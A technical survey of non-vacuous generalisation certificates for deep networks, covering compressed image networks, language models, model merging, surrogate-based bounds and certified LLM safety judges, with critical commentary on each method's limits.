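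The learner can try many files and keep the one with the best certificate, but the file must contain everything the learner takes from the data. This includes the choice of settings, which adds log₂ K bits if there are K possible combinations. The architecture and random initial weights add no bits if the learner fixes them before seeing the data. The certificate covers one fixed network, so computing it doesn't require sampling weights.

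### Image networks

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, used this idea to get the first non-vacuous certificate for ImageNet. They started from a MobileNet, a small network designed for phones, set 67% of its weights to zero and rounded the rest to a few shared values. The file had 452 kilobytes. They then added Gaussian noise to the nonzero weights, which barely changed the accuracy. Because the network tolerates this noise, the file specifies its weights more precisely than necessary, and the bound gives back the surplus, about 102 kilobytes here. (Their certificate therefore covers a stochastic predictor.)

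The remaining 350 kilobytes are about 2 million nats, or 1.6 nats per training image. The network classified 65% of the training images correctly, and its certificate bounds the error at 96.5%. Random guessing among a thousand classes has an error of 99.9%. The same approach gave a bound of 46% on MNIST. Zhou and colleagues estimated that a network with 90% training accuracy and a 30-kilobyte file would have a sharp bound. The PAC-Bayes-kl formula gives a bound of about 32% for such a network.

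In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues made the files much smaller by training in a random subspace. They write the network's D weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pw

where θ₀ contains the random initial weights, P is a fixed random matrix and w is a vector with only d entries, far fewer than D. The decoder can regenerate θ₀ and P, so the file only has to describe w. The learner rounds each entry of w to one of L values and trains those values together with w. Arithmetic coding then uses fewer bits for the common values than for the rare ones. With d = 1,000, seven values and an average of 2 bits per entry, the file has about 2,200 bits, including the list of values and their frequencies. This is about 1,500 nats.

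A larger d fits the data better but needs a longer file, so they chose the d that gave the best certificate and recorded it in the file. Their best MNIST file was 0.38 kilobytes, compared with 6.23 for Zhou and colleagues' method. On ImageNet the file shrank from 358 to 46 kilobytes, but the certified error bound only fell from 96.5% to about 94%. That bound and file size imply that the compressed network misclassified roughly three quarters of the training images.

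The certificates depend on structure in the data. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the pixels of CIFAR-10 images, convolutional networks became harder to compress and lost their advantage over fully connected ones. With shuffled labels, the certificate was 100% for every d. They also found nearly the same certificates for gradient descent on small batches as on the full data set (11.6% and 11.2% on MNIST), and concluded that the randomness of small batches isn't necessary for generalisation.

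*Position* (2025), a critique of generalisation measures for deep learning, disputes that such bounds explain why the original network generalises. If a bound is tight only because it accepts a large training error in the compressed network, it arguably measures the quality of the compression. The critique also found that the KL term stays almost flat as the training set grows, although a good measure should reflect how the learning problem changes with more data. This objection weakens the claim in the 2022 paper's title that the bounds can "explain generalization", but it doesn't affect the certificates, which improve with more data if the KL term stays flat. Lotfi and colleagues note that their bounds give better guarantees for smaller networks, while larger ones tend to generalise better.

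### Language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. This creates two problems for the theorem, because tokens in the same text depend on one another and the cross-entropy loss, measured here in bits per token, has no upper limit.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, solved the first problem by treating each document as one example. For the second, they mixed the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary:

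p(token) = (1 − α) · p_model(token) + α/V

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, about 50,000 for GPT-2. With α = 0.1, the loss varies by at most about 19 bits, and the mixing raises it by at most 0.15 bits per token. They pick α after training to get the best bound. They also estimate the training loss from a sample of the documents, which takes 45 minutes on one GPU instead of three days on eight.

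SubLoRA shortens the file by combining the random subspace with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA represents the change to each weight matrix as a product of two narrow matrices, and SubLoRA generates their entries from a short vector w through a fixed random projection. LoRA alone gave vacuous bounds on the next-token error, and the subspace alone fitted the data poorly. For GPT-2 models trained from scratch, SubLoRA certified a loss of at most 12.1 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for random guessing, and a next-token error of at most 96.2%. Unlike the bounds for image networks, these bounds improved as the models grew, up to more than 800 million weights.

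These guarantees are weak, and *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the certified GPT-2 models wrote ungrammatical text. The paper's own method instead counts every token as an example. Given the preceding text, the difference between a token's loss and its expected value averages to zero, so the sum of these differences is a martingale. Azuma's inequality limits how large that sum can get even though the tokens are dependent.

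This allows far longer files. The data set contains 1.2 trillion tokens, and LLaMA2-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, takes up about 140 billion bits when rounded to 2 bits per weight, or 0.08 nats per token. By a rough calculation with α = 0.1, the penalty is 3 to 4 bits per token, while random guessing gives a loss of about 15. Lotfi and colleagues therefore got non-vacuous bounds for models that people actually use by rounding the weights after training, without changing the training itself. The versions fine-tuned for dialogue had looser bounds because they predict ordinary text less well.

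The change of unit also weakens the guarantee. The 2024 bound limits the model's average loss when each next token is redrawn and the preceding text from the data set is kept. It doesn't cover new preceding texts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the bound is still informative because many different tokens can follow the same text, so a model that had only memorised the actual next tokens would do badly on redrawn ones. Both bounds cover only next-token prediction, not other properties such as whether the model's answers are correct.

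### Merging existing networks

*Model Merging* shrinks the search without using a file. Kim, Gouk and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable*, start from k networks with the same architecture and combine them as

θ = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + α_kθ_k

The learner fits only the merging weights α, so the prior and posterior are Gaussians over a few numbers, however large the networks are. Kim and colleagues give both Gaussians a variance of 0.05 and centre the prior on equal merging weights. Moving seven merging weights by 0.2 each adds only 2.8 nats to the KL term.

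One experiment merged seven fine-tuned versions of CLIP ViT-B/32, an image model with about 88 million weights. The merging weights were learned from 100 labelled images in a data set that was not used to fine-tune any of the seven. With one merging weight per network, ordinary training gave a certificate of 36.0% on MNIST and a test error of 13.5%. Training on the bound lowered the certificate to 34.5% but raised the test error to 14.9%.

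Using separate merging weights for each layer lowered the test error to 11.3%, but the KL term was about 1,270 nats, far too large for 100 examples. Training on the bound lowered the certificate to 53% but raised the test error to 34%. Also training the prior on half of the images gave the best result, a certificate of 30.9% and a test error of 11.7%.

Kim and colleagues' main results cover only the five image data sets, out of eight, on which merging worked. The published certificates also estimate the training error from as few as ten sampled merges, without correcting for sampling. In a rerun with 1,000 samples, the MNIST certificate was 34.1%, and the standard correction would raise it to about 39%. A variant that restricts α to a finite grid avoids this sampling problem because it certifies one fixed merged network, but its bound is slightly looser.

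The results for language models are less convincing. Kim and colleagues merged versions of Mistral-7B, using 100 examples from each of 15 reasoning tasks. Seven of these tasks have two possible answers, and on four of them the certificate is above 50%, so it does not guarantee better accuracy than guessing. On the other three, the certificates are 35.7%, 36.8% and 42.9%. But the unmerged Mistral-7B made 21, 19 and 27 mistakes on the same 100 examples per task. It is a fixed network, so a test set bound applies to it and gives about 29%, 27% and 35%.

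### Certifying a network through a simpler one

All the certificates so far cover a network that the method has compressed, merged or made noisy. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, certify an unmodified target network f by comparing it with a simpler surrogate h. As in the nearest-neighbour certificates of Göring and colleagues, the comparison rests on how often the two models disagree:

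R(f) ≤ R(h) + the probability that f and h disagree

A compression or PAC-Bayes bound limits R(h). The disagreement between the two networks doesn't depend on the correct labels, so one can count it on unlabelled examples that neither network has trained on and apply the binomial test set bound to the count.

The targets were a convolutional network for MNIST with a test error of 0.5% and an 18-layer network for CIFAR-10 with a test error of 5.8%. Bazinet and colleagues made each compressed surrogate by training a network on part of the data (20% for MNIST, half for CIFAR-10) and adapting it with SubLoRA on the rest. The certificates, which hold with 99% probability, were 2.5% for the MNIST surrogate and 3.5% for its target, and 20.2% and 35.1% for the CIFAR-10 pair. Disagreement between surrogate and target adds about 15 points on CIFAR-10 because the surrogate, with a test error of 15%,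 often differs from a much better target.

With stochastic surrogates in the style of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, the target certificates were 4.8% and 28.1%. In both cases the surrogate learned almost nothing after the first stage. The CIFAR-10 files were about 0.03 kilobytes and the stochastic surrogates' KL terms were below 5 nats, so the train-test-split objection also applies here. The tightest target certificates, 1.8% and 17.4%, came from a surrogate trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest.

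Labels would make this indirect method unnecessary, as they would for Göring and colleagues. If the roughly 9,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 examples had labels, counting the target's own mistakes on them would give about 6.5%.

Bazinet and colleagues also train surrogates to imitate their targets, DistilBERT and GPT-2 models fine-tuned to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews. Each surrogate learns from its target's answers on the unlabelled set, so the disagreement bound must hold for every possible surrogate, and the length of the file counts twice. On a loss with a maximum of 0.18, the certificates were 0.059 for DistilBERT and 0.152 for GPT-2, while both targets had test losses of about 0.01. The disagreement bound can also be used alone. It showed that some versions with 4 bits per weight have error rates at most about 2 points above those of the originals, although neither the 4-bit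 versions nor the originals have useful certificates of their own.

### Judges for language models

A judge is a language model that checks the output of another model, for instance by labelling it safe or unsafe. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Tom Lamb, Philip Torr and Tim Rudner certify such judges after adapting them to a new set of safety rules.

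They start from five existing safety models, from the Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. These weights stay frozen. The learner trains a tiny adapter that changes each weight matrix W₀ to

W = W₀ + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from a decomposition of W₀, and the P matrices are random and fixed. Only the vector v is trainable. It has one to four entries, and all the matrices in a layer share it. Training uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Afterwards, the learner rounds the entries of v, writes them to a file and calculates the certificate on the training examples. The prior gives each adapter a probability of 2^(−l), and the frozen model is part of the decoder.

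At this size, most of the file is overhead. The 8-billion-weight Llama Guard has 32 layers, so an adapter with one 2-bit entry per layer takes 64 bits. Storing a 16-bit scale for each layer, which the decoder uses to undo the rounding, adds another 512 bits. Lamb and colleagues use one scale for the whole network, which reduces the total from 576 bits to 80. Including the file's header, this lowers the KL term from 410 nats to 63, though the random seed and the choice of settings add a few more nats. With 792 examples and a training error of 17%, the certificate falls from 67% to 36%.

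The table shows the range over the five models. For comparison, it includes ordinary LoRA adapters, whose settings Lamb and colleagues chose by test error.

| Data set | Examples | Test error, LoRA | Test error, tiny adapter | Certificate, tiny adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 8.7–11.2% | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8.0–11.6% | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 10.6–11.8% | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
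| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.0–14.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

The LoRA adapters are more accurate, but their files are 0.8 million to 28 million bits long, and all their certificates are 100%. The tiny adapters' certificates depend much more on file length than on the size of the frozen model. With 300,000 examples, these certificates are within two percentage points of the test error.

Lamb and colleagues also certify the Brier loss, the squared difference between the probability the judge assigns to a text being unsafe and the correct label (0 or 1). This loss matters when a system blocks a response only if that probability is above a threshold. The tiny adapters' Brier certificates range from 0.129 on BeaverTails to 0.337 on Egida.

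They compared the certificates with validation bounds, holding out between 0.1% and 50% of the training data. The PAC-Bayes certificates were tighter when the held-out share was small, by up to 0.27 on Egida and 0.24 on OpenAI Moderation. The validation bounds became tighter at about 10% held out on these two data sets and at about 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two never differed by more than 0.03.

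The largest advantages are little help in choosing a method, because 1% of Egida is only eight examples. The learner could also use a validation bound with the more accurate LoRA adapter, because that bound doesn't depend on the length of the file. With 10% of Egida held out, or 79 examples, a judge with a 9% error rate on them would get a validation bound of about 19%, compared with 36% for the best PAC-Bayes certificate on Egida. The LoRA adapter would have slightly less training data, but that is unlikely to raise the bound to 36%.

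A judge's certificate holds only while the monitored model, its system prompt and the distribution of user requests stay the same. The requests can include attempts to trick the model, as those in Egida do, but new kinds of attack change that distribution. Recalculating the certificate for an existing adapter takes one pass over labelled examples from the new distribution.

### What each certificate covers

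The methods differ in how they use the bound and in which model the guarantee covers.

| Method | Use of the bound | Model covered | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, 2018 | Computed after training and compression | Compressed copy with noisy weights | Error rate |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2022 | Chooses the subspace and rounding | Compressed network | Error rate |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2023 | Chooses the amount of compression | Compressed language model, mixed with uniform predictions | Bits per token, next-token error |
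| Lotfi and colleagues, 2024 (LLaMA) | Computed after training | Rounded copy, mixed with uniform predictions | Bits per token |
| Kim and colleagues, 2025 | Computed after training, or used as the training loss | Random merges, or one merge from a grid | Error rate |
| Bazinet and colleagues, 2026 | Chooses the surrogate, not the target | Unmodified target | Error rate, cross-entropy (needs labels), Huber loss |
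| Lamb and colleagues, 2026 | Computed after training; chooses among settings | The rounded judge, as deployed | Error rate, Brier loss |

### Pretraining as a prior

The 80-bit adapter works because the frozen model can already recognise unsafe text. The certificate's complexity penalty depends only on the difference between the adapted judge and the pretrained one. If the file had to include the frozen model, its 8 billion weights at 2 bits each would add about 11 billion nats to the penalty.

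In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues replaced the random initial weights θ₀ with weights trained on another data set. Starting from ImageNet weights lowered the certificate from 58.2% to 35.1% on CIFAR-10, and from 94.6% to 81.3% on CIFAR-100. These certificates cover only the new task and don't explain why the pretrained network generalises.

As with any prior, the pretrained weights must not depend on the certified examples. The model may have seen many similar texts, but if it has seen the examples themselves, it may have memorised their labels. A tiny adapter could then reach a low training error that wouldn't carry over to new data, and the certificate would understate the true error. Likewise, a judge's prompt adds nothing to the file size if it is fixed in advance, but it must be included in the file if the learner picks it by its results on the certified examples.

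The 2024 bound for LLaMA avoids this condition because its file contains every weight. For the judges, Lamb and colleagues say only that they aren't aware of the four data sets being in the frozen models' training data. OpenAI Moderation and BeaverTails have been public since 2023, before either family of safety models came out, so an overlap is possible. CLIP learned from images collected from the web, which could include public data sets like those Kim and colleagues used. Using examples collected after the pretrained model's release would remove this doubt.
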